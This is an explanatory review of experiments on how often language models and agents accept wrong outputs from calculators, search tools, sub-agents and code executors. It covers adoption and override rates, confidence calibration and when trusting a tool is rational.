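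Newer models also struggle with long numbers, though only at greater lengths. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Many errors came from misaligning the two numbers, often because of how a model splits digits into chunks of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided most of these errors when it could run code, but that doesn't help an agent whose code executor is the faulty tool.

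Models also caught errors more often on equations they could solve themselves. Similarly, LaCour's students doubted the subtraction more than the division. But GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and Command-R+ rejected most of the wrong values even on equations they had never solved. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model might supervise tools by judging whether one is credible and switching to another if it is not. GPT-3.5 and Command-R were poor candidates for this role because they let many errors pass on equations they could not solve.

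### Errors that a household robot makes by itself

An experimenter chose every calculator error. To study errors that arise on their own, Sun and colleagues used ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows instructions such as putting a cooked apple in the sink. They ran a robot system called FILM, in which one tool, an object detector, lists what is in view and another, an action planner, picks the next move. If the detector mistakes a tomato for an apple, the planner sends the robot to the tomato.

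Two models that can read images, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, judged 490 outputs of the planner and 214 of the detector. They received the robot's camera image, its task and progress, and a description of the tool, and had to accept or reject the output. The correct verdict on a planner output depended on whether the action then succeeded in the simulator. The models were supposed to reject a detector output only if it was wrong about an object that mattered to the task.

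Sun and colleagues scored the verdicts with F1, which combines precision P, the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right, with recall R, the share of true positives that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Tool | Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Best of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action planner | GPT-4o | 43 | 57 | 60 |
| Action planner | Gemini-1.5-Pro | 49 | 64 | 65 |
| Object detector | GPT-4o | 68 | 68 | 69 |
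| Object detector | Gemini-1.5-Pro | 60 | 67 | 67 |

F1 scores of 60 to 69 are modest, because a model that always gave the same verdict would score 67 if that verdict were right for half of all outputs (50% precision and 100% recall). The checklist gave the best results for the planner, which can fail in many ways, such as when the robot is too far from an object, something blocks its path, or the shelf is full. Confidence scores did not help. For the planner, the confidence score was the success rate of the last five actions, which may be a poor predictor of whether the next one will succeed.

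Some of the reasoning was sensible. After the robot had twice failed to open a microwave, moving forward after each attempt, one model inferred that the robot had probably been standing too far away. Forward moves were harder to judge than picking up or putting down objects, because the model had to estimate distances and could not use the objects as clues. Some failures were also impossible to predict from the image, because the simulator sometimes prevents the robot from putting an object on a surface that visibly has room.

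With the detector, the models' main problem was rejecting outputs they should have accepted. They judged faulty outputs better when these contained more mistakes, but did extremely badly when the detector had made none. They also rejected many outputs whose mistakes did not matter for the task, so they had trouble applying the concept of a critical error, on which Sun and colleagues had based their definition.

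### Old models, pasted results and single answers

The five models in the calculator experiment are long out of date, so GPT-3.5's 23 percent is not a reliable estimate for a current model. A user wrote in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that OpenAI shut off two preview versions of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026.

Yang and colleagues also gave six newer models the same wrong results of arithmetic code in different ways. The mean adoption rate was 40.2 percent when the results came from an actual tool call, 1.8 percent when the user supplied them in the prompt, and 3.8 percent when they appeared under a heading as background information. The models could use the tool only in the first condition, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but a test with pasted results could badly underestimate how often an agent accepts its own calculator's errors.

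The models in the 2024 experiment also gave one answer and stopped, so they could not call the calculator again or carry a wrong value into a later step. Adeniji and colleagues allowed both. They gave eight models school-level word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value on 15 percent of calls, usually off by 1 or 2 or with two digits swapped. They did not warn the models. When a program could tell which value the agent went on to use, seven of the models used the wrong one at most 11 percent of the time, while Llama-3.1-70B used it 63 percent of the time. All eight sometimes replaced the wrong value with another without comment or another call to the calculator.

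These were small numbers that a model can easily work out without a calculator. Adeniji and colleagues gave five of the models chemistry questions with energies such as −46.2465. The models never repeated a faulty calculation, and the share of wrong calculator results they used rose from 11 to 63 percent. The exact size of that rise is uncertain because the chemistry errors were of a different kind, mostly shifts of 5 percent.

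## How error size and the model's own confidence affect acceptance

Sun and colleagues related whether models rejected wrong calculator outputs to six features of the problem, including the size of the error and whether the model could solve the equation unaided. A few months earlier, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) had studied similar influences in *ClashEval*, using documents instead of a calculator. They altered the answer in each document by graded amounts and measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to its own words. Their six models are long out of date, but later studies have borrowed the design.

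### Graded errors in documents

The 1,294 questions covered drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each came with a passage that contained the answer. A model answered each question first without the passage and then with it. The second prompt included an instruction to use the retrieved text but no warning that the text might be wrong.

Wu and colleagues multiplied the correct doses, records and news figures by ten different factors between 0.1 and 10. They shifted years by up to a century. They made three grades of error in names and places, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" (slight), "Bilgorn Grevalle" (significant) or "Blob Lawnface" (comical).

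No model called a tool in this experiment, because the passage was already in the prompt. The lack of a tool call probably matters less for documents than for calculations. Yang and colleagues found that six newer models adopted wrong search results 75 percent of the time when the results came from a tool call and 77 percent when the user supplied them.

| Model | Document wrong, model right: kept its answer | Document wrong, model right: adopted the document's answer | Document right, model wrong: adopted the document's answer |
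|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

The middle column is close to an override rate, since it covers only questions that the model had answered correctly by itself. Wu and colleagues summarise it as over 60 percent, which is true of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, but the figure for Claude Opus is about half that. Claude Opus followed correct documents as often as GPT-4o did, so its resistance to wrong ones did not come from a general distrust of documents.

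The further a document's value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it, so a benchmark with more small errors would have produced higher acceptance rates. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 milligrams, while the correct answer was 30. It accepted a document that gave 45, but returned to 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300.

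In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4o accepted a tenfold change to the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating, but the benchmark's reference answer was itself wrong. It gave the time as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of over 700 kilometres an hour. Skaters take more than twelve minutes, so the altered time of 8 minutes 10 seconds was closer to the truth.

### Confidence from token probabilities

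A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Wu and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer that the model gave without a document. Converted back to a probability, the confidence C in an answer of n tokens is

C = exp[(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n]

An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a confidence of 0.6. Wu and colleagues could calculate this score for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, whose token probabilities were available.

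The more confident a model was in its own answer, the less often it followed the document. This held in all six subject areas, but the effect was moderate. When confidence was ten points higher, models followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often.

Wu and colleagues then used confidence to choose between a model's two answers. Their simplest rule, keeping the answer with the higher probability, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 69.3 percent. The rule still favoured the document, because answers given with a document nearly always had high probabilities. This is probably because a word already in the prompt is easy to predict, whether or not it is true. Wu and colleagues therefore ranked the two kinds of answer separately and compared percentiles, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.4 percent.

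The correction also made models more likely to keep a wrong answer when given a correct document. The rate rose from 2.1 to 8.5 percent for GPT-4o and from 2.1 to 18.8 percent for Llama-3. The correction was still worthwhile on this benchmark, which deliberately included many wrong documents, but it could lower accuracy in ordinary use, where most documents are right.

### When it is rational to believe the tool

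Suppose that the model is right with probability c and the tool with probability r, that their errors are independent, and that two wrong answers never coincide. The model and the tool then agree only when both are right, which has probability rc, so they disagree with probability 1 − rc. The probability that the tool is right and the model wrong is r(1 − c). Therefore:

P(tool right | disagreement) = r(1 − c) / (1 − rc)

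For a model that is right 90 percent of the time (c = 0.9), this gives:

| Tool's reliability r | Tool right | Model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

The tool is the better bet whenever r(1 − c) is larger than c(1 − r), which simplifies to r > c.

Whether a model should accept a document that contradicts its own answer depends on how likely the model is to be right on that question. GPT-4o answered only 46.7 percent of the ClashEval questions correctly without a document. If it had no further information about its accuracy on each question, and documents were normally right 95 percent of the time, the document would be right in 91 percent of disagreements, so following it would be sensible. GPT-4o's 60.8 percent is a failing only to the extent that the model could distinguish its correct answers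 from its incorrect ones.

The size of the disagreement is further evidence. Let m(d) be the probability that a wrong answer from the model is off by an amount d, and t(d) the same probability for a wrong value from the tool. Leaving aside cases where both are wrong, the odds that the tool is right are

[r(1 − c) / c(1 − r)] × [m(d) / t(d)]

With c = 0.9 and r = 0.99, the first factor is 11, so the odds start at 11 to 1 in the tool's favour. Suppose the two answers differ by a factor of a thousand, and gaps that large are 50 times as common among the tool's errors as among the model's, perhaps because the tool sometimes confuses grams with milligrams. The odds become 11 to 50, so the model should keep its answer. But a large gap can also count against the model. If the model often drops digits in long multiplications and the calculator rarely fails that way, a tenfold gap is a reason to trust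 the calculator even more.

An agent rarely knows r, but an experimenter can state it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models two-option questions about the latitude of cities. They then reported the answer of a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent, and compared the change in confidence with the change that probability theory prescribes. Models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. They also changed their answers less often when their first answer was visible. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time with the first answer visible and 32.5 percent with it hidden. An agent might therefore accept a wrong tool output less often if it writes down its own answer before calling the tool, though this experiment used an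 adviser rather than a tool.

### Disagreements that no experimenter planted

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, measured how often a model's own answers differ from its tool-based answers when nobody has corrupted the tool outputs. They asked seven models each question twice, telling them to use only internal memory one time and only tools the other, and counted a tool-memory conflict whenever the two answers differed. The questions came from five standard tests, mostly of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

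| Model | Conflict | Only the tool-based answer right | Only the memory answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Watt 8B | 48.6% | 4.8% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| QwQ | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 44.0% |

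Cheng and colleagues report an average conflict rate of 49.8 percent, but the seven rates average 39.9 percent.

In the three models with the fewest conflicts, the tool-based answer was right two to three times as often as the memory answer. In the other four, the memory answer was right more often, by a wide margin in three of them. Such a model would do better to rely on its memory when the two answers conflict. The tools may still have worked correctly, since a model can also call the wrong tool or misread its output.

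The figures also show that the independence assumption is far from accurate. Among the questions that Cheng and colleagues could classify, GPT-4o was right about 79 percent of the time from memory and 83 percent with tools. If the errors were independent and two wrong answers never matched, the answers from memory and with tools would differ on 34 percent of questions. They differed on about 14 percent. On 9.4 percent of all questions, GPT-4o was wrong both from memory and with tools, and the two answers did not conflict. The same model reads the question and writes the tool's input, so a misunderstanding can make both answers wrong. Agreement with a tool is therefore weaker confirmation than the formula implies.

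Cheng and colleagues showed GPT-4o its answer from memory and the tool's conflicting answer, and asked it to settle the conflict. It chose the tool's answer in 41.7 percent of the cases where only memory was right, and the answer from memory in 41.9 percent of the cases where only the tool was right. A prompt that told models to watch for misinformation reduced conflicts by only 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Even this small reduction is hard to interpret, because two answers can agree and both be wrong.

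### When a tool overturns a correct belief

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, ask how much authority a tool's evidence should have over what a model already believes. They express belief in the correct answer as log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], which is 0 when p is one half and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. Let η (eta) be the log-odds before the tool call, ν (nu) the log-odds that the tool's evidence supports, and λ (lambda) the authority of that evidence, from 0 to 1. The revised log-odds ρ (rho) are a weighted average:

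ρ = (1 − λ)η + λν

A model that starts at a probability of 0.9 and gives half the authority to evidence supporting 0.7 ends at about 0.82. Zhao and colleagues prove that if η is at least as high as the tool's expected ν, giving the tool any authority λ above zero increases the expected loss. If η is lower, giving the tool some authority helps.

This threshold depends on the averaging rule, under which weaker evidence always lowers a stronger belief, even when both favour the same answer. Independent evidence should add up instead. If a calculator that is right 70 percent of the time agrees with the model, the model should become more confident. The theorem also fixes λ before the tool returns anything, so it can't be used to decide how to treat an obviously absurd value.

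To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues gave three open models multiple-choice questions with working Python and Wikipedia-search tools. They recorded the probability on the correct option before and after each tool call, and estimated ν from the results of similar calls. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the main model, tool calls raised this probability by 17 points on average. But it fell by 11 points where the model's belief was stronger than the tool's estimated support. In those cases, 15.2 percent of calls turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 0.5 percent of other calls.

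Part of that contrast comes from how the groups are formed. A model that starts out wrong has no correct answer to lose, and very high probabilities have more room to fall than to rise. Zhao and colleagues checked this by shuffling the changes among questions of similar difficulty from the same benchmark. In the shuffled data, the correct option's probability fell from above one half to below it by chance in 10.2 percent of the high-belief calls, compared with 15.3 percent in the real data. The effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison of 15.2 with 0.5 suggests.

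Since the tools' outputs had not been falsified, much of the harm came from how models used them. One question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. Before using Python, Qwen3-Coder-30B assigned 99 percent probability to the correct option, which gave both the number 98,770 and an equivalent formula. Python returned 98,770 and confirmed that the formula was equivalent, but the model then switched to an option that gave only the number.

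Zhao and colleagues also tested whether limiting a tool's authority prevents such reversals. They took cases in which a model had switched away from a confident correct answer when using a tool, and annotators condensed the misleading information into a short false clue. They then gave the models the same clue under different introductions, without running a tool. The table shows how often the models switched away from the correct answer.

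| Introduction to the false clue | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Nemotron 30B | Qwen3.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An external tool reports it | 77.0% | 51.9% | 20.5% | 49.8% |
| It is additional reference information | 63.7% | 26.8% | 41.9% | 44.1% |
| The model's earlier reasoning may have overlooked it | 78.6% | 44.1% | 85.0% | 69.2% |
| A tool reports it, with a warning that tools can be wrong | 37.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 19.1% |

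The warning helped all three models. The word "tool" did not have a consistent effect, since Qwen3.5-9B resisted a tool's claim better than the same claim presented as reference information. The suggestion that the model had overlooked something was the most harmful on average. These rates are weak evidence of how often such reversals happen, because the questions were chosen after a model had already gone wrong on them. Zhao and colleagues also did not give the models true clues with the same warning, so we don't know how often it would lead them to reject correct information.

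### Whether large errors are caught and small ones pass

ClashEval supports the common claim that models catch large errors and miss small ones, but only on average. Multiplying a dose by ten makes it both numerically distant from the correct value and medically implausible, but an error can have one of these properties without the other. If a town's population is given as 200,000 instead of 20,000, the error is tenfold, yet someone who doesn't know the town would accept it. An age of 130 instead of 100 is only 30 percent too high, but it is implausible because nobody has lived that long. An error can also be a mismatch of type, as when a search for a chancellor's name returns the number 11.

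Models seem to catch wrong answers most easily when the answer is of the wrong type. In the search experiment by Yang and colleagues, adoption fell from 68.0 percent for plausible wrong answers to 36.9 percent for fictitious or implausible ones and 12.6 percent for answers to unrelated questions. The size of a numerical error mattered less in their code experiment, where models adopted 35.5 percent of results that were wrong by a factor of up to 2 and 24.5 percent of those wrong by a factor between 2 and about 100. The sign made a bigger difference. Among the smaller errors, models adopted 56.3 percent of results with the right sign and 14.7 percent of those with the wrong sign. A model can often check a sign without doing the calculation, but it needs at least a rough answer of its own to notice that a result is three times too large.

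*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) gave five small open models factual questions and wrong tool outputs. The outputs were always the same type of answer as the correct one and varied only in their distance from the truth. "Near" errors resembled the correct answer, while "far" errors came from a different period or country. With near errors, the four models trained to follow instructions kept their own correct answers only 6.5 to 17.1 percent of the time, and far errors did not significantly raise that rate for any of them. The fifth model, a version of Llama without that training, kept its correct answers 19.4 percentage points more often with far errors than with near ones.

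When their own answer was also wrong, all five models repeated a far value less often than a near one. So the instruction-tuned models responded to the distance, but this didn't protect their correct answers. The test covers only small models and the 443 questions for which a far answer was available, but it suggests that some of the apparent effect of error size in other experiments comes from the error's implausibility or type.

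A model may repeat even an implausible value if the task does not call for judgment. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had models turn structured facts, some of them false, into sentences. The models reproduced false facts almost as faithfully as true ones, with a difference of 0.05 on a five-point scale. That is correct behaviour for a program meant to report its input, but an agent that summarises a corrupted database the same way will pass the errors on.

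### Where confidence is a poor guide

Confidence can protect a correct answer only if it tracks accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 percent. The models tested in ClashEval were not well calibrated. Llama-3 had an average confidence of 73 percent without documents but got 23 percent of the answers right. GPT-4o was overconfident about names (85 percent confidence, 45 percent accuracy) but underconfident about Olympic records (50 percent confidence, 63 percent accuracy). A single confidence cut-off for ignoring the document would therefore be too low for names and too high for Olympic records.

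Rescaling can correct some of this overconfidence. Kumaran and colleagues divided the raw scores behind Gemma's probabilities by 3.3, which turns a confidence of 99 percent on a two-option question into about 80 percent. They fitted this divisor on 40,000 questions about latitudes, and a developer would need similar data for each kind of task. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) notes that the confidence a model states in words is also often poorly calibrated, and that agreement among repeated answers is more reliable but still overestimates how much a model knows.

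A wrong tool output can also raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports that misleading context can turn a model's correct answers into wrong ones that it holds with high certainty. Zhao and colleagues found similarly high confidence in tool-assisted runs that ended in a wrong answer. Even when the tool's evidence contradicted that answer or was irrelevant to it, the model was at least 80 percent confident in the answer in 98.2 percent of cases, so a user who checked only the final confidence would have missed nearly all of these errors.

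A better method, which Wu and colleagues used in 2024, is to compare the model's answer with the tool to its answer without it. Zhao and colleagues tried a newer version, which runs the model once with the tool and once without it, then keeps the answer whose final probabilities are more concentrated on one option. This was 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate than choosing between the two runs at random. When the runs disagreed, the method picked the right answer only 34 to 39 percent of the time, largely because both runs were wrong on more than 40 percent of those questions.

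## Corrupted search results, sub-agent reports and code output in fourteen models

In the broken-calculator experiment and in *ClashEval*, the researchers put the wrong value straight into the prompt, so the models never called a tool. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test in which fourteen models called three kinds of tool themselves: a web search, a code executor, and a sub-agent, which is a second language model that does part of the job and reports back. Most of the fourteen are small or medium-sized, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

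### Three tools and their wrong outputs

The search task used 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a collection that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The answers to 147 of them never change, 127 change slowly and 144 change fast. Agents wrote their own queries and received up to five results per call. Before an agent saw the results, another model rewrote them to support a wrong answer, of one of three kinds. If the question was who the German chancellor is, the plausible answer was a former chancellor, Olaf Scholz. The mismatched answer was "11", which is correct for a different question. The nonexistent answer was an invented name, Teslan Fengrave. (For dates and numbers, the nonexistent answer was an absurd value, such as the year 54543 instead of 1971.)

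The rewriting also removed the right answer, and rephrased queries led to the same wrong one. The fault was permanent, so an agent could get the right answer only from its own memory.

In the sub-agent task, a user asked for summaries of three documents by title. The 45 documents were 15 well-known scientific papers, 15 nineteenth-century novels, and 15 papers published after every model's training data ended. The sub-agent returned five sentences on each document but never the document itself. One corrupted version replaced a main claim with a false one. For example, the report on *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer design behind most language models, said the Transformer uses convolution instead of attention. The other kept all the true claims and added a false one.

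The code task had 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each of addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The agent wrote Python code and ran it, and the experiment changed every number in the output. For a true output o and an error of p percent, the wrong output o′ is

o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100 and s is +1 or −1

If the true output is 25 and the error is 20 percent, r is 1.2, and the agent receives 30 (25 × 1.2), 20.83 (25 ÷ 1.2), or the negative of either. Each of the four combinations of direction and sign applied to 75 problems.

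The smaller errors had a p between 1 and 100 percent, and the larger ones between 101 and 10,000 percent. Yang and colleagues sampled p on a logarithmic scale, so about half of the smaller errors were below 10 percent. An error below 10 percent changes 25 to a number between 22.7 and 27.5 if the sign is unchanged. The largest error changes 25 to 2,525 or about 0.25.

Running the code again gave the same wrong answer, but an agent could have exposed the fault by printing a known number. The factor applied to every number, so in the 20 percent example, printing 2 would have returned 2.4.

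### Average adoption and override rates

| | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption, plausible corruption | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override, plausible corruption | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Adoption, other corruption | 12.6% (mismatched), 36.9% (nonexistent) | 27.3% (added claim) | 24.5% (larger error) |
| Override, other corruption | 6.6% (mismatched), 26.8% (nonexistent) | 19.9% (added claim) | 22.7% (larger error) |

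For code, "plausible" here means the smaller errors, including those with the wrong sign.

The search figure of 68 percent is easier to excuse than the override rate of 56.4 percent, because believing the search results was often sensible. The agents were right only about half the time without searching, many questions concerned recent events, and the results contained nothing to contradict the wrong answer.

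In the code task, the override rate was almost as high as the adoption rate, so being able to solve a problem hardly protected a model from accepting a wrong result. One likely reason is that the models did not use this ability. The prompt told them to use the tool, and a model that can work out a logarithm over several lines of reasoning has not done so when it sends the expression to Python. It may therefore have no answer of its own to compare with the wrong number that comes back.

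The code rates may also be too low, because for this task Yang and colleagues divided by all runs, including any in which the agent never received tool output. In a separate batch with a working executor, GPT-OSS-20B received no output in 52 of 300 runs. If it skipped the tool as often in the main test, its adoption rate would rise from 54.6 percent to about 66 percent when counting only the runs in which it received a wrong value.

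The sub-agent rates have a different problem because a summary can leave a claim out. When six of the models received correct reports, their final summaries contained the true main claim 68.1 percent of the time, so an agent that trusted every report would score nearer 68 than 100 percent. The same six models adopted the false claim 39.0 percent of the time. The lower rate for added claims also doesn't show that the agents found them suspicious, because an extra claim is easy to drop from a summary.

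Agents adopted mismatched search answers by far the least often, but still did so in about one run in eight. They adopted nonexistent answers about three times as often. Accepting a nonexistent name is somewhat understandable, since a politician who took office after a model's training ended would also be unfamiliar to it, but this doesn't justify accepting the year 54543.

A language model judged whether the agent had adopted the wrong value in each search answer and summary. It agreed with human judges on 197 of 200 search answers and 119 of 126 summaries, and most of its mistakes were adoptions it missed.

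### Differences between models

The table gives adoption rates under plausible corruption. It leaves out the two Qwen models' reasoning versions, which had lower rates on all three tools.

| Model | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1% | 36.4% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.0% | 45.4% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 22.5% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 78.9% | 61.4% | 21.0% |
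| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.7% | 49.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | 49.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 75.7% | 38.6% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.9% | 42.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 83.4% | 40.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.2% | 28.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |

A model that resists one tool's errors may accept another's. Muse Glimmer adopted wrong code output least often but accepted two thirds of the plausible wrong search answers. GPT-5.4 mini was among the best models at resisting wrong sub-agent reports but among the worse ones with code. All four GPT models solved at least 85 percent of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet they adopted wrong output on 49 to 60 percent of the problems they could solve. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same family, but GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse than GPT-OSS-20B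 on code.

Yang and colleagues also gave four larger models 90 of the search questions with plausible wrong answers. They ran each question once with the search tool and once without.

| Model | Questions on which it saw the wrong answer | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

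These rates are below the averages for the fourteen models, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than all four on the full set of questions, with an override rate of 21.3 percent. The samples are too small to rank the four models. Sonnet 5's override rate, for instance, has a 95 percent confidence interval from 14 to 55 percent. Each question had only one unaided run, so some answers that a model "knew" may have been lucky guesses. The larger models did not take the code or sub-agent tests.

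As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the same test on newer models. The nearest later studies mostly use models of the same generation or older. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 31 mathematics problems, corrupting at most one tool result per problem. With working tools, both models solved every problem that the researchers could grade. After receiving a wrong result, Sonnet 5 solved 22 of 27 and Haiku 4.5 solved 21 of 29. This test was easier because the models could solve the problems without tools and a repeated call returned the correct value.

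Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested agents that analyse small data tables. In one example, an agent must find the store with the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name. Wrong outputs cut GPT-5.4 mini's success rate on 34 numerical tasks from 100 to 32 percent in a software framework called LangGraph, but only from 97 to 62 percent in another, smolagents. A model's success rate with wrong outputs may therefore depend a good deal on the framework it runs in.

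One study, *Search Engines Never Say No* (Selvendran, 2026), includes newer models, but the fault in its search tool was obvious because the tool refused to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded by answering from memory. They might behave quite differently if the tool returned a plausible wrong answer.

### Changing facts, hard operations and wrong signs

Models adopted plausible wrong search answers 59.7 percent of the time for facts that never change, 66.1 percent for slow-changing facts and 76.6 percent for fast-changing ones. The override rate barely changed, at 53.9, 53.6 and 56.1 percent, so the rise in adoption seems to come mainly from questions that the models could not answer by themselves. The search tool may not have caused all of the rise, because many of the plausible wrong answers used to be correct, and a model with old training data might have given the same answer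 without searching.

Several models accepted corrupted results that contradicted a permanent fact they knew. All fourteen correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tool, but after reading the corrupted results, several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space without going into orbit.

*FutureBench* (2026) found a larger effect of recency in tests that gave models false passages about facts from before and after their training cutoffs. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7 percent of the time for the earlier facts and 92.0 percent for the later ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the rates were 79.9 and 93.4 percent.

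The sub-agent results follow the same pattern for scientific papers. Agents adopted 24.0 percent of the false claims about well-known papers and 55.4 percent of those about new ones. The override rate for new papers was 49.4 percent. Models had not seen these papers, but they can sometimes guess a finding from the title. The title *Human ticklishness is a widespread, culturally shared and bodily organized sensory experience*, for example, contains most of that paper's finding.

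The adoption rate for false claims about novels, including *Moby-Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*, fell in between at 40.8 percent, but it varied widely by model. Gemma 4 31B adopted 0.7 percent of these claims, while GPT-OSS-20B adopted 71.7 percent.

In the code task, the operation made a big difference:

| Operation | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Remainder | 15.8% | 15.8% |
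| Division | 36.6% | 36.4% |
| Multiplication | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| Power | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| Logarithm | 57.1% | 57.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B adopted every wrong logarithm, including those for problems it could solve unaided, but only 20.7 percent of the wrong sums. A model can add two numbers almost as it reads them, but a logarithm takes several steps to compute and so takes much more work to check.

The sign of the output explains some of these differences. Among the smaller errors, models adopted outputs with the right sign far more often than outputs with the wrong sign, even on problems they could solve (50.9 percent against 15.5 percent). Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 31B never adopted an output with the wrong sign, while GPT-5.4 nano adopted 43.8 percent of them.

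A positive number raised to any power stays positive, so a negative answer is impossible. Half of the wrong outputs for powers were negative, and eight of the fourteen models had adoption rates between 45 and 50 percent for this operation. One would expect such rates from a model that checks only the sign of the output, rejecting every negative one and accepting nearly every positive one regardless of size.

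Even when the sign was right, models adopted 20.5 percent of the wrong sums and 64.4 percent of the wrong products, so sign does not fully explain the difference between operations.

### Harder tasks and two tools at once

Yang and colleagues tested three to seven of the models on each of three harder tasks, because single expressions and short factual questions are not typical work for an agent.

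| Task | Tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions that require two to four linked facts (MuSiQue) | Search | 58.9% | 47.3% |
| 60 multiple-choice questions about long texts (QuALITY) | Sub-agent | 94.7% | 91.9% |
| 871 word problems with large numbers (GSM-Hard) | Code | 21.5% | 21.4% |

The QuALITY figures are the highest in the paper, but they are not the strongest evidence of misplaced trust, because the agent had good reason to believe what it read. It never saw the text, only a report of eight to ten sentences in which one decisive sentence was false. The models got 40.3 percent of the four-option questions right without a report and 99.2 percent with a correct one, while blind guessing would give 25 percent. Someone guessing blindly would get a question right at least twice in three tries about 16 percent of the time, so a fair number of the answers that the report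 "overrode" were probably guesses.

The models adopted wrong outputs less often in word problems than in bare expressions, even though they found the word problems harder to solve unaided. The wrong outputs in the word problems always kept the right sign, so we should compare them with the sign-preserving errors in the main test. GPT-5.4 mini adopted 75.1 percent of those errors, but only 17.5 percent of the wrong outputs in word problems. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 40.7 and 1.7 percent. A story may lead a model to work through the steps itself, or it may make a wrong result look odd, as the grandmother's age did for LaCour's students. The operations in word problems may also be easier to check than logarithms and powers.

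In the last of these tests, six models had to use two tools in a row. In each of the 54 problems, the agent had to find a fact from literature, match it to a number in a table, and use that number in a calculation. Suppose the correct fact matches 12 in the table and the calculation is multiplication by 7, so the answer is 84. If a false search result leads the agent to 15 instead, it will ask for 15 × 7, and an executor whose output is 20 percent too high will return 126 instead of 105. The false fact always matched another row of the table, so the lookup did not reveal the error.

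| Tools | Accuracy, both correct | Accuracy, both corrupted | False fact adopted | Wrong calculation adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent and code | 98.8% | 26.2% | 49.1% | 55.0% |
| Search and code | 98.4% | 19.8% | 62.6% | 52.7% |

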